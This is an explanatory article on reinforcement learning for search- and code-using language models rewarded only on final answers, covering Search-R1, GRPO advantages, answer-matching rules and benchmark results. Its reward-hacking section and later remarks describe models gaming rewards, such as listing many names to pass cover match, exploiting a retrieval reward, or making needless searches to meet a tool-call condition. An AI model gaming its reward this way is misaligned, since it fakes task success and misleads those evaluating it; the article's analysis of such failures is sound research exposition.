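# Training tool-using language models on final answers alone, and how answer-matching rewards are gamed

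## What does it mean to reward a tool-using model only for its final answer?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it can use only what training stored in its weights, so it lacks information about recent events and often makes up obscure facts. Developers address this by connecting the model to other software, such as a search engine that fetches passages or a code interpreter that runs programs. To use this software, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a set format that makes the software run, such as a search query between two tags. The software's output is then added to the text, and the model continues writing from there.

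The model has to learn when to call a tool and what to put in the call. People can write good examples for it to imitate, but from early 2025 many research groups turned to reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts at a question, and a training program raises the probability of whatever the model wrote in the attempts that scored well. In the simplest version, the program compares the final answer with a stored reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The queries, the passages and the reasoning don't affect the score.

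The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing what to write next. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. An outcome reward scores a rollout by its final answer alone, while a process reward scores something earlier in the rollout, such as a query or a retrieved passage.

### One question through the loop

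"Who was president of the United States in the year that Citibank was founded?" is a multi-hop question, because the model has to find the founding year before it can search for who was president that year. Questions like this are the main test of the training recipe that *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) developed and that later papers copy or dispute.

Jin and colleagues use a prompt of one short paragraph, with the question added at the end. The model must reason inside one pair of tags each time it gets new information. If it finds that it lacks some knowledge, it may write a search query inside a second pair. When it needs nothing more, it writes the answer inside a third pair, "without detailed illustrations". The prompt allows any number of searches but doesn't recommend searching. Jin and colleagues deliberately left out all advice on how to solve a problem so that they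 could observe what the training itself produced.

*GrepSeek* (2026), a paper on a rival way of searching, includes a rollout in which a Search-R1 model handles the Citibank question well. The model first reasons that it needs the founding year and searches for "when was Citibank founded". The search engine returns a Wikipedia passage on the bank's start in 1812 as the City Bank of New York. The model picks out the date in a line of reasoning, then searches for "who was president of the United States in 1812" and gets the article on that year's presidential election. It concludes that James Madison was president and answers with his name. The reference answer, as *SSRL* (2025) records it for the same question, is "james madison", and the rollout scores 1.

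A rollout can also fail after a single search. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) reproduces one from a Search-R1 baseline in which the model sent the whole question to the search engine as one query. The first passage returned gave the founding date, June 16, 1812. Without any reasoning or a second query, the model then answered James Buchanan, who took office in 1857. The paper attributes the error to a failure to retrieve the evidence, which is only partly right, since the passage contained the date. The answer scores 0, as it would have if the model had not searched at all.

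Both rollouts follow a simple loop. The model writes until it closes a query tag, closes an answer tag, or produces the end-of-text token. After a query, the software extracts the query, retrieves the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts them between their own tags, and lets the model continue. After an answer, the rollout ends. If the model stops without a query or an answer, the software inserts a stock sentence saying that the action was incorrect and the model should think again.

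Each pass through the loop uses one action, and the budget is four. The successful Citibank rollout used three. In the algorithm as Jin and colleagues write it, answering also uses an action, so a model that searched four times could not answer. But some of the rollouts they print contain four searches followed by an answer, so the code they ran apparently allows a final answer after the budget is used up.

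Limits on turns and tokens affect what the model learns, because a rollout that hits one without giving an answer scores 0. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with a cap of ten turns and 8,192 tokens. At the start of training, 62 to 68 percent of its rollouts hit the token cap. The researchers suspect that the cap acts as a hidden penalty on length, but their evidence is correlational.

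A finished rollout mixes text that the model wrote with text that the search engine inserted, up to 500 tokens per search. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each token in the rollout, so applying it to every token would train the model to reproduce sentences from Wikipedia that it didn't write. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text by multiplying the training loss by 1 at tokens from the model and by 0 at tokens from the search engine. Without this mask, training goes visibly worse. The retrieved passages still influence what the model writes next.

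Jin and colleagues tested the mask by removing it. On a base model with 7 billion parameters, the average share of exactly matching answers over seven test sets was 43.1 percent with the mask and 34.3 percent without it. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 30.3 and 26.2 percent. They call the advantage consistent, which slightly overstates it, because the smaller model scored slightly higher without the mask on two of the seven sets. The average gain is still large. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mask with a different reward and different training data.

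### How a string comparison becomes a score

The score comes from comparing two short strings, the model's final answer and a reference answer. The several methods for doing this all first normalise both strings, usually by converting them to lower case and deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Here $N(a)$ is the normalised answer and $G$ is the list of reference answers, since some answers have more than one acceptable form.

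Exact match, the reward in Search-R1, is all or nothing:

$$\mathrm{EM}(a, G) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(a) = N(g) \text{ for some } g \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Cover match is more lenient. It requires only that a reference answer appear somewhere inside the model's answer:

$$\mathrm{Cover}(a, G) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(g) \text{ is a substring of } N(a) \text{ for some } g \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

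Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the answer has $m$ words, the reference has $n$, and they have $c$ words in common. Precision is the share of the answer's words that belong to the reference, $P = c/m$; recall is the share of the reference's words that turn up in the answer, $R = c/n$. The score is their harmonic mean, taken for whichever reference answer gives the highest value:

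$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

(When the strings share no word, the score is 0.) For the reference answer "james madison", the three rules give these results:

| Final answer | Exact match | Cover match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Madison | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| President James Madison | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Madison | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| James Buchanan | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Abraham Lincoln | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

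Models actually gave both of the wrong answers. Buchanan came from the one-query rollout above, and Lincoln came from the model that *GrepSeek* introduces, which had found the 1863 charter of another forerunner of the bank. Token F1 gives "James Buchanan" half credit because he shares a first name with Madison. That score is just below the one for the surname "Madison" alone, which any human marker would accept.

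Exact match has the opposite problem. Jin and colleagues print a rollout in which the model is asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's first album. The reference answer is "The Blue Album", a nickname. The model answered "Weezer", the album's actual title, and scored 0. They class this as a failure in which the model could not break down the problem or was misled by irrelevant passages. But the passage said that the album was self-titled and often called by the nickname, so the comparison seems to be at fault.

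Recipes differ in which rule they train on. Chen and colleagues use token F1, except that an answer sharing no word with the reference earns 0.1 if the rollout follows the required format and 0 if it does not. Any other answer earns its F1 score, whatever the format. This is not a pure outcome reward, since the format check covers the whole rollout, but it does not depend on the quality of the queries. Jin and colleagues left out a format reward because their trained model already kept to the tags. Each rule has weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit. For example, a cover match does not penalise an answer for naming extra people.

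### Why leave the steps unscored?

Training by imitation requires someone to produce worked examples of good searching. Chen and colleagues consider it often impractical to label the steps of a multi-search problem because of the cost and time involved. An outcome reward needs only questions with answers, which researchers have been collecting for years. Chen and colleagues' training set has 19,938 questions, none of which comes with an example of a good query.

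A search engine is also a technical obstacle to ordinary training, which calculates how a small change to each weight would change the error. That calculation cannot pass through a search engine, which is not differentiable. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it treats the search engine as part of the environment, like the board in a game, and needs only a score at the end.

String comparison also removes the need for a learned reward model, a second network that developers train on human preferences and use to score answers. Jin and colleagues avoided one because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward, and because retraining the reward model adds computation and complexity. A string rule runs almost instantly and always gives the same answer the same score, even when that score is wrong.

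Rewarding only the final answer assumes that a model trained to get answers right will also learn to search well. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly and argues against it. The paper also shows that process rewards can require less labelling than is usually supposed. Its own process reward gives 1 if the retrieved text contains a reference answer anywhere and 0 if it does not, so it needs no labels beyond the question-and-answer pairs that an outcome reward already uses. It does require the researchers to decide what good searching looks like, and outcome rewards appealed to researchers such as Jin and colleagues partly because they avoid that decision.

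### From the score to the update

Formally, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected score while staying close to the model it started from:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is a rollout that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces together with the search engine, and $r$ is the score. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. Its weight $\beta$ is small, 0.001 in Search-R1, so the score mostly determines how the policy changes.

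A raw score of 1 or 0 is a poor guide by itself. A correct answer to an easy question carries little information, while a correct answer to a question that the model nearly always gets wrong carries a lot. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that came out of work on mathematical reasoning in 2024, handles this by comparison. For every question it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them all, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

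$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. To keep any single step from going too far, GRPO looks at the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the new policy and under the policy that wrote the rollout. It maximises, averaged over the model's own tokens,

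$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

less the drift penalty. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the usual choice here, a token in a good rollout stops gaining once its probability is 20 percent above where it began.

Suppose the model tries the Citibank question five times, the group size in the GRPO runs of both Jin and colleagues and Jayadas and colleagues. One rollout ends in Madison and four end in somebody else. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 once and 0.04 four times, which average to 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. (This uses the population standard deviation. Code that uses the sample version arrives at about +1.79 and −0.45, which changes nothing of substance.)

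If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each incorrect one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The method therefore gives a rollout more weight when its outcome is rarer in the group. For example, if four of five rollouts are correct, each of the four gets +0.5 and the incorrect one gets −2.

If all five rollouts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The model learns nothing from the five wrong answers, apart from a slight pull back towards the starting model. The same happens when all five answers are correct, though then it hardly matters.

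When a weak model is trained on exact match, every rollout in a group often scores zero. Early in training, between 4.5 and 4.8 percent of rollouts from Jayadas and colleagues' small model matched the reference exactly. If every question were equally hard, about 78 percent of groups of five would contain no correct rollout. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share must have been higher. Token F1 reduces the problem because wrong answers seldom overlap with the reference to the same degree. Jayadas and colleagues think this is why exact match did worst among the three rewards they compared. They did not record how much scores varied within groups, so the explanation remains a hypothesis, though a plausible one.

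#### Who gets the credit?

Wang and colleagues explain that all the tokens the model wrote in a rollout share one advantage. The query that found the decisive fact, the query that found nothing and the filler sentence between them all receive the same advantage of +2.

In one of Jin and colleagues' successful rollouts, the model was asked whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. Its first query was just the two names with "or" between them, which Jin and colleagues call "not very meaningful", and the passage it retrieved gave neither birth date. The later queries were better, and the model answered correctly. A GRPO update would make everything the model wrote in that rollout more likely, including the first query. Conversely, a model that finds 1812 with a well-aimed first query but then names the wrong president gets −0.5 for the whole rollout, including the good query.

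This is less of a problem than it sounds, because training averages over many rollouts. A helpful query appears more often in rollouts that succeed, so the increases in its probability outweigh the decreases and the model learns to make it. A query that doesn't affect the outcome appears in successful and failed rollouts alike, so the increases and decreases cancel on average. Training therefore has no steady tendency to strengthen or weaken useless queries, and habits that don't reduce the reward can persist.

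Most of the Search-R1 experiments used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead of GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the rollout's final score at each token. With Jin and colleagues' settings, and ignoring the drift penalty, a token's advantage is the final score minus the critic's estimate at that point. The advantage therefore varies along the rollout, but the final score is still the only evidence of success. A pointless query in a rollout that ends in a correct answer has a positive advantage as long as the critic's estimate was below 1 when the model wrote the query.

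### Hacks and plain defects

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. The problem is older than language models. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to collect points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program outscored human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same reappearing targets, without finishing the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that year by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, listed reward hacking as one of five research problems. Economists had long known that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, a pattern called Goodhart's law.

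A question-answering model rewarded by cover match could do something similar by listing every president of the early nineteenth century. The list would score 1 because it contains "james madison", even though the model has not answered the question.

Many failures in trained search models are defects rather than reward hacking, because the model gains no score from them. In one of Jin and colleagues' failed rollouts, the question concerned a film with the actors Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. The model sent the query "film that starred Steve Cochran and Ray Teal" and got a passage that did not settle the matter. It then wasted an action by sending the identical query, which returned the same passage. It named the wrong director and scored 0. Wang and colleagues count duplicate queries as a deficiency in search behaviour, along with malformed queries and answers given without any search. The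 outcome reward fails to correct these defects, but calling them hacking would suggest that the model had learned a trick for raising its score.

One way to tell whether a behaviour earns reward is to ask how the score would change without it. *SSRL* includes a rollout on the Citibank question in which the model sends the same query about the president in 1812 twice and then answers correctly. Without the second query, the answer would still be Madison and the score still 1, so the repetition did not contribute to the reward. Without the surplus names in the list of presidents, the model would have to choose one name and might well choose wrong, so the surplus names were earning the reward.

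Whether a model has hacked its reward sometimes depends on what the designers intended. A model that answers "James Madison" from memory, without searching, gets full marks under all three rules. It has done the task if the designers wanted only a correct answer, but it has arguably hacked the reward if they wanted an answer based on retrieved evidence. The reward rule doesn't specify which they wanted.

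The training curves of Wang and colleagues contain another doubtful case. While they rewarded only retrieval, the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained the answer kept rising, but the share of final answers that were correct peaked at around 50 training steps and then fell abruptly. They write that the model had begun to exploit the reward, which it may have done by retrieving text that merely happened to contain the right string. But the model could also have become worse at answering without gaming the reward, because nothing in that stage of training rewarded correct final answers.

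### The seven test sets

After training, researchers also use matching rules to measure accuracy on questions outside the training data. Most papers on search training report results on the same seven question sets that Jin and colleagues used for Search-R1.

| Test set | Linked facts needed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 | Questions that people typed into a search engine |
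| TriviaQA | 1 | Trivia questions |
| PopQA | 1 | Facts about particular people, places and works, many of them little known |
| HotpotQA | 2 | Combining or comparing facts from two Wikipedia articles |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2 to 4 | Following chains of facts across Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | Longer chains, built so that each step depends on an earlier one |
| Bamboogle | 2 | Hand-written questions that a popular search engine could not answer directly |

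A model's training data determines which datasets are unfamiliar to it. Jin and colleagues trained on the training portions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the other five datasets were new to their models. Chen and colleagues trained only on MuSiQue, the hardest of the seven judging by models' scores, as did Jayadas and colleagues.

Papers tend to summarize the results as a plain average of the seven scores, so each set has the same weight whatever its size. Bamboogle has 125 questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA has 12,576. One more correct answer on Bamboogle raises its score by 0.8 percentage points and the seven-set average by about 0.11, as much as a hundred more correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

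## Does rewarding only the answer make models more accurate?

Rewarding only the answer made models much more accurate in Search-R1, on average across seven datasets. Jin and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Their best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 percent exact match, and the best 3-billion-parameter model in the main comparison averaged 32.5 percent. The strongest untrained alternative was one-shot retrieval, which searches once using the question itself and adds the retrieved passages to the prompt before the model answers. It averaged 30.4 percent with the larger model and 27.0 percent with the smaller one.

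Every method that searched used the same retriever, the same copy of Wikipedia and three passages per search, and every trained method used the same training questions, so a better search engine or better training data can't explain the gap. Jin and colleagues report the gap as a relative improvement of 41 percent for the larger model and 20 percent for the smaller, or 12.7 and 5.5 percentage points.

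The 43.1 percent is the best of several runs, though. Jin and colleagues used two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and started each from either a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruct model, which its developers have also trained to follow instructions. With the larger model, the four combinations' average scores ranged from 35.0 to 43.1 percent. The lowest still beat one-shot retrieval, and so did the run without the mask on retrieved text.

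### Where the gain comes from

Jin and colleagues also trained the same models on the same questions without a search engine. At 7 billion parameters, this control model averaged 27.6 percent, against 18.1 percent for an untrained model that answered directly. Training on answers raised the average by 9.5 points even without search.

Part of that gain probably comes from how the models write their answers. When Jin and colleagues prompted the untrained 7B model to reason step by step before answering, its average fell from 18.1 to 10.6 percent, and the 3B model's from 13.4 to 1.5 percent. It is more likely that the models wrote longer or messier answers, which exact match scores as 0, than that reasoning erased what they knew. Reinforcement learning on exact match would teach a model to write short answers in the expected form, whether or not it can search.

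Training with the search engine added another 15.5 points, but this gain combines the effects of having passages to read and of learning how to search for them. Jin and colleagues did not train a model with the same reward on passages from a single fixed search, which would have separated the two effects. Their scores on the individual test sets allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

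| 7B model | Single-fact questions (3 sets) | Multi-hop questions (4 sets) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 22.7 | 14.6 | 18.1 |
| Trained, no search | 34.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Untrained, one-shot retrieval | 44.2 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| Trained with search | 52.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |

If the gains from training and from passages simply add up, the untrained model's score on single-fact questions would rise from 22.7 to 56.1 percent, with 11.9 points from training and 21.5 from passages. The trained search model scored less than that, so the two gains are enough to explain its score without any learned searching. On multi-hop questions, the same sum gives about 28 percent, but the trained search model scored 36.1. The extra 8 points or so are the best evidence in these results that the model learned to search in several steps.

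The two benefits may not simply add together, and the untrained rows use the instruct model while the trained rows start from the base model. Still, the pattern makes sense, because one search is often enough to find a single fact but rarely enough to find a chain of them. The 3B base model seems not to have learned to run several searches in a row. It averaged about 17 percent on the multi-hop sets after training, against 15 percent for one-shot retrieval.

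The course of training also suggests this. Over the first 100 steps, the 7B base model's rollouts became much shorter as it dropped filler words, and its reward rose only slightly. After that, it searched more often, the added passages made its rollouts longer, and its reward rose substantially. Searching and reward rose together, but that doesn't establish that the extra searches were good.

### Practice against imitation

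Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, tested whether models learn to search as well by imitating examples as by reinforcement learning. They had a 7B instruct model attempt questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, kept 4,768 rollouts with good reasoning, and trained models to imitate them. They trained other copies by reinforcement learning. Across three multi-hop test sets, the Qwen model averaged 60.6 percent cover match after reinforcement learning and 50.1 percent after imitation. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 58.2 and 48.2 percent.

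In one of their examples, the question was when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the king's name, found William IV, then searched for the date of his death and answered 20 June 1837. The imitating model wrongly recalled that the last Hanoverian king was George III and searched only for the date of his death. It then treated the date it found as confirmation that he was the last.

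Reinforcement learning used about 130,000 attempts (16 rollouts on each of 8,148 questions), while imitation used fewer than 5,000 examples. Those examples also came from a model no larger than the ones being trained, and a stronger teacher might have narrowed the gap. Song and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that reinforcement learning also generalises better. For Qwen, its advantage over imitation was 15.9 points on HotpotQA and 9.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, both of which supplied training questions. On Bamboogle, the only test set that did not, the advantage was 6.4 points, or eight questions out of 125.

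Song and colleagues' recipe also rewards more than the answer. In a short first stage of 350 questions, a rollout earned half a point for searching at least once and half a point for correct format, and the answer didn't affect the reward. The second stage rewarded the answer's token F1 and deducted 2 for bad format. When they skipped the first stage, the Llama model stopped searching and answered directly. Search-R1's Qwen models learned to search more without a reward for searching, so whether an answer reward is enough to get searching started seems to depend on the model.

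Song and colleagues trained the Qwen model with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, then connected it to Google without further training. Its score on Bamboogle improved by 18.2 percent. That appears to be a relative figure, which would mean a rise from 52.8 to about 62.4 percent, or twelve more correct answers. The model evidently kept searching when the search engine changed. It is harder to credit the training with the size of the gain, because another model, GPT-4o-mini, summarised the web pages before the trained model read them, and Google may have found better material.

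### Code interpreters

In mathematics the usual tool is a code interpreter. A language model makes slips in long calculations and can't check ten thousand cases one by one, but it can write a short program to do either. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained base models to write such programs, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. (Under GRPO this gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.) The models had no worked examples to imitate. The prompt asked them to combine reasoning with programs, and whenever a model finished a block of code, the software ran it and inserted the output. As in Search-R1, training masked the inserted text.

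Li and colleagues discarded proofs and questions whose answers were hard to check, which left 75,149 competition questions, and then selected 28,740 of balanced difficulty. Their 7B model solved 43.3 percent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 14 percentage points more than a model trained by reinforcement learning without the interpreter. That is a difference of about four problems, because the examination has only 30. The result is more convincing than the AIME score alone because the tool-using model also scored higher on the four other test sets, one of which has 500 problems.

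In the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40 to 80 percent, and more of the code ran without errors, although the reward didn't measure either. When Li and colleagues subtracted half a point for code that failed to run, accuracy didn't improve. They suspect that such a penalty pushes a model towards code that is simple enough to run without errors but too simple to help.

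The main drawback was slower training. A training step took 118 seconds without the interpreter and 237 seconds with one call per response. Allowing two calls raised average accuracy by about 2 percent but lengthened each step to 288 seconds.

A program's output is easier to learn from than a retrieved passage. The interpreter returns the result of exactly the computation the model specified or, if the code fails, an error message that usually identifies the problem. In one of Li and colleagues' rollouts, the error was that an integer "is not subscriptable", meaning that the code had treated a single number as a list. The model corrected the code and reached the right answer. A search engine, by contrast, returns its top three passages whether or not they are relevant. A passage about the wrong film or king looks much like one about the right one, so the model must determine for itself whether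 the search failed.

The final comparison is also less ambiguous, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and none has two names, as the Weezer album does. But a program that implements the wrong formula still runs without an error message and prints a wrong number. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the model caught an error only because it had first solved the problem in words and then noticed that the program gave a different answer.

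ReTool, the other well-known 2025 recipe for mathematics with code, trains the model to imitate worked solutions before it uses the reward. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), which retrains ReTool to compare it with its own newer method, reports that this first stage uses 2,000 solutions containing code. Reinforcement learning then uses the same prompt, so that the model keeps what it learned.

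### When training collapses

Longer training doesn't always produce a better model. In Search-R1's experiments, the reward rose faster with GRPO than with PPO, but collapsed after many steps. Jin and colleagues preferred PPO because it stayed stable.

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a model when this occurs, using BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model handles a series of requests by calling functions, such as looking up a fare, booking the flight and fetching the invoice. A rollout scored 1 only if it left the system in the correct state and its calls agreed with a reference sequence, so the reward was stricter than a pure outcome reward. Training with GRPO alone lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.5 percent to zero, and that of a 1.7-billion-parameter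 model from 12.5 to 1.5 percent.

Training raised too far the probability of a few special tokens that mark where a tool call begins and where a turn ends. These tokens first appeared as fragments in ordinary sentences, and by the end the smaller model was opening a tool call and immediately ending its turn. This output earned no reward, so the collapse is a training defect and not reward hacking.

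The collapsed 1.5B model still had the underlying skill. Hao and colleagues tested it on a second benchmark that uses a different format for tool calls, and it scored 24.75 percent, close to the untrained model's 26.0 percent. When they put the same benchmark into the format used in training, the untrained model scored 31.6 percent and the collapsed model scored zero.

Interrupting the reinforcement learning with rounds of imitation helped. After each stretch of reinforcement learning, Hao and colleagues trained the model on correct solutions to the questions on which every rollout had failed. This brought the two models to 20.0 and 23.25 percent. Doing all the imitation first was less reliable. It worked for the 1.5B model, but the 1.7B model's score later collapsed to zero, which Hao and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the formats of the two stages. ReTool avoids this mismatch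 by using the same prompt throughout.

The remedy, interleaved imitation, tied the 1.5B model's skill to the training format. On the benchmark with the unfamiliar call format, the model trained this way scored 8.75 percent, far below both the untrained model and the collapsed one. Hao and colleagues used very small models and only 300 training questions, so their study can't show how often larger models collapse. The 2026 reports show that developers of larger systems do take precautions against instability.

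### What deep-research systems train on in 2026

A deep-research system is an agent that may spend hundreds of steps searching the web, reading pages and running code before it answers. A common test is BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers take persistent browsing to find. Accuracy figures from 2025 are out of date on this test. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a March report from the developer MiroMind, lists 43.4 percent for Tongyi DeepResearch, a leading open system of 2025, and 54.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. MiroMind's own H1 scored 88.2 percent. By August, *ABSeeker* (2026) reported 55.3 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, using training that gives separate credit to individual steps.

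The small models of the Search-R1 generation would answer few such questions. *CAFE* (2026) tests 7B models on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. The untrained model matched 4.4 percent of the answers exactly. Imitation raised this to 5.3 percent and GRPO to 6.8 percent. The improvement is real but tiny. These models had trained on much less demanding searches, whereas ABSeeker's training questions were all in the style of BrowseComp.

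MiroThinker-1.7's reinforcement learning still mainly rewards a correct final answer, with a penalty for bad format. A language model judges correctness because string matching works poorly on the varied answers of a web agent. Reinforcement learning is the last of four training stages. The model first learns planning, reasoning and summarising from a large collection of single steps, then imitates complete expert rollouts, and then learns to prefer rollouts with correct answers over those with incorrect ones. The reward therefore refines a model that can already search, whereas Search-R1's models had to learn to search through the reward.

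MiroMind also sets aside the questions that its stronger agents fail to solve and uses them for reinforcement learning. To guard against instability, it adds a penalty that stops training from pushing unlikely tokens in failed rollouts ever closer to zero probability. The reward only partly explains the high score. MiroThinker-1.7 without additions reached 74.0 percent on BrowseComp. The other 14 points come from a mode added in H1 that checks individual steps and the whole chain of evidence while the system is answering.

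Other recipes from 2026 add conditions or scores to the answer reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has a language model grade the answer between 0 and 1, but a rollout can earn a positive score only if at least two tool calls succeeded. The rule is meant to stop the model from answering from memory, but the report acknowledges that a model can still make two unnecessary searches and then give the answer it already knew. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a citation score to the outcome reward, after finding that agents trained on outcomes alone cited fewer pages than they had before reinforcement learning.

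Academic papers still use the plain outcome reward, but mostly as a baseline to improve on. *TRACE* (2026) keeps exact match with a small format bonus and adds a method for crediting single turns. *EG-GRPO* (2026) uses GRPO with a score of 0 or 1 as its first baseline.

Systems that write long reports can't use answer matching, because a report has no single reference answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 50% of the reward on a list of criteria that a language model checks, 20% each on format and citations, and 10% on sufficient searching. *O-Researcher* (2026) bases 60% on a language model's judgement of quality and 20% each on tool use and format.

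All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their training recipes. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Autonomous Research Agents* that even released agents typically lack a reward specification that others could rerun. The high BrowseComp scores of commercial systems such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore can't be counted as evidence for or against rewarding the answer alone.

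## Do the trained models search when and how they should?

A model can answer more questions correctly after training and still search badly. Wang and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with GRPO on exact match alone, following the Search-R1 setup, and ran them on the seven test sets. They counted a rollout as defective if the model never searched, sent the same query twice, or made an invalid call, such as one with a broken tag or a blank query.

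| Model | Rollouts | Retrieval recall (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Clean | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| 3B | Defective | 43.2 | 19.8 |
| 7B | Clean | 67.9 | 56.9 |
| 7B | Defective | 37.4 | 17.4 |

For the 3B model, 23.4 percent of all rollouts were defective, as were 33.3 percent of the rollouts that failed to retrieve the answer. For the 7B model, 19.6 percent of the rollouts that failed to retrieve the answer were defective, as were about 11 percent of all rollouts, judging by the recall scores.

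The exact-match scores for the 3B model should be read with some caution because their average, weighted by how common each kind of rollout was, is 44.5 percent, while Wang and colleagues report an overall score of 36.0 percent. The weighted average of the recall scores is consistent with the reported total of 59.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the defects lower accuracy, but the gap alone doesn't show this, because a hard question can cause both the defect and the failure. For example, the model may well repeat a query because the first search found nothing useful. Part of the recall gap also follows by definition, since a model that never searches has no retrieved text to contain the answer. Even if the defects caused the whole gap, removing them would raise the 3B model's recall by only about 5 points, and two thirds of its retrieval failures came from rollouts without these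 defects.

### Training the search first

An intervention gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues split the training into two stages and called the method DeSA. The first stage rewards the model for retrieving text that contains a reference answer, whatever it finally answers. The second stage starts from the resulting model and rewards exact match only. The 3B model changed as follows:

| Training | Defective rollouts (%) | Retrieval recall (%) | Exact match (%) |
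|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 |
| DeSA, after stage 1 | 14.6 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| DeSA, after stage 2 | 7.0 | 64.5 | 40.3 |

Unweighted average accuracy over the seven test sets rose from 33.6 to 36.3 percent. More than half of that gain came from Bamboogle, where the model answered about 14 more questions correctly. The 7B model's average rose from 39.6 to 41.8 percent, a smaller gain but a more convincing one because the model improved on six of the seven sets.

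DeSA improved the models, but it's less clear that removing the defects caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tried deducting 0.2 from the reward for any defective rollout in the first stage. At the end of that stage, 5.1 percent of rollouts were defective, compared with 14.6 percent without the deduction. Yet the final model averaged 34.7 percent, below plain DeSA's 36.3 percent. Its recall during training also fell behind plain DeSA's after about 40 steps. The model probably gained accuracy from learning to find answers, with the fall in defects largely a by-product.

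To test whether two stages were necessary, Wang and colleagues also trained a 3B model in a single stage, with half the reward for recall and half for exact match, and it averaged 35.0 percent. They think that mixing the rewards creates conflicting pressures, since a rollout that finds the right passage but gives the wrong answer still gets half a point. Excluding Bamboogle, the mixed reward gained 0.4 points over answer-only training and the two stages gained 1.3, which favours separate stages by a small margin.

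### Searching too much and too little

A rollout with none of the three defects can still include an unnecessary search or omit a necessary one. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines over-search as a query whose answer the model could have worked out from its own knowledge and the text it already had, and under-search as a step in which the model doesn't search and reaches a wrong conclusion.

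To measure over-search, they cut a rollout off just before a query and add a sentence telling the model to answer that query from its own knowledge. A second model, QwQ-32B, then judges whether this answer matches the one the model reached after searching. If it does, the search counts as unnecessary. To measure under-search, they take each step where the model didn't search, have a stronger model answer the same sub-question, and count a mismatch as an error.

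In the earlier Citibank example, the query about the president in 1812 would count as over-search if the model could already name Madison. The rollout that named Buchanan without searching for the president would count as under-search.

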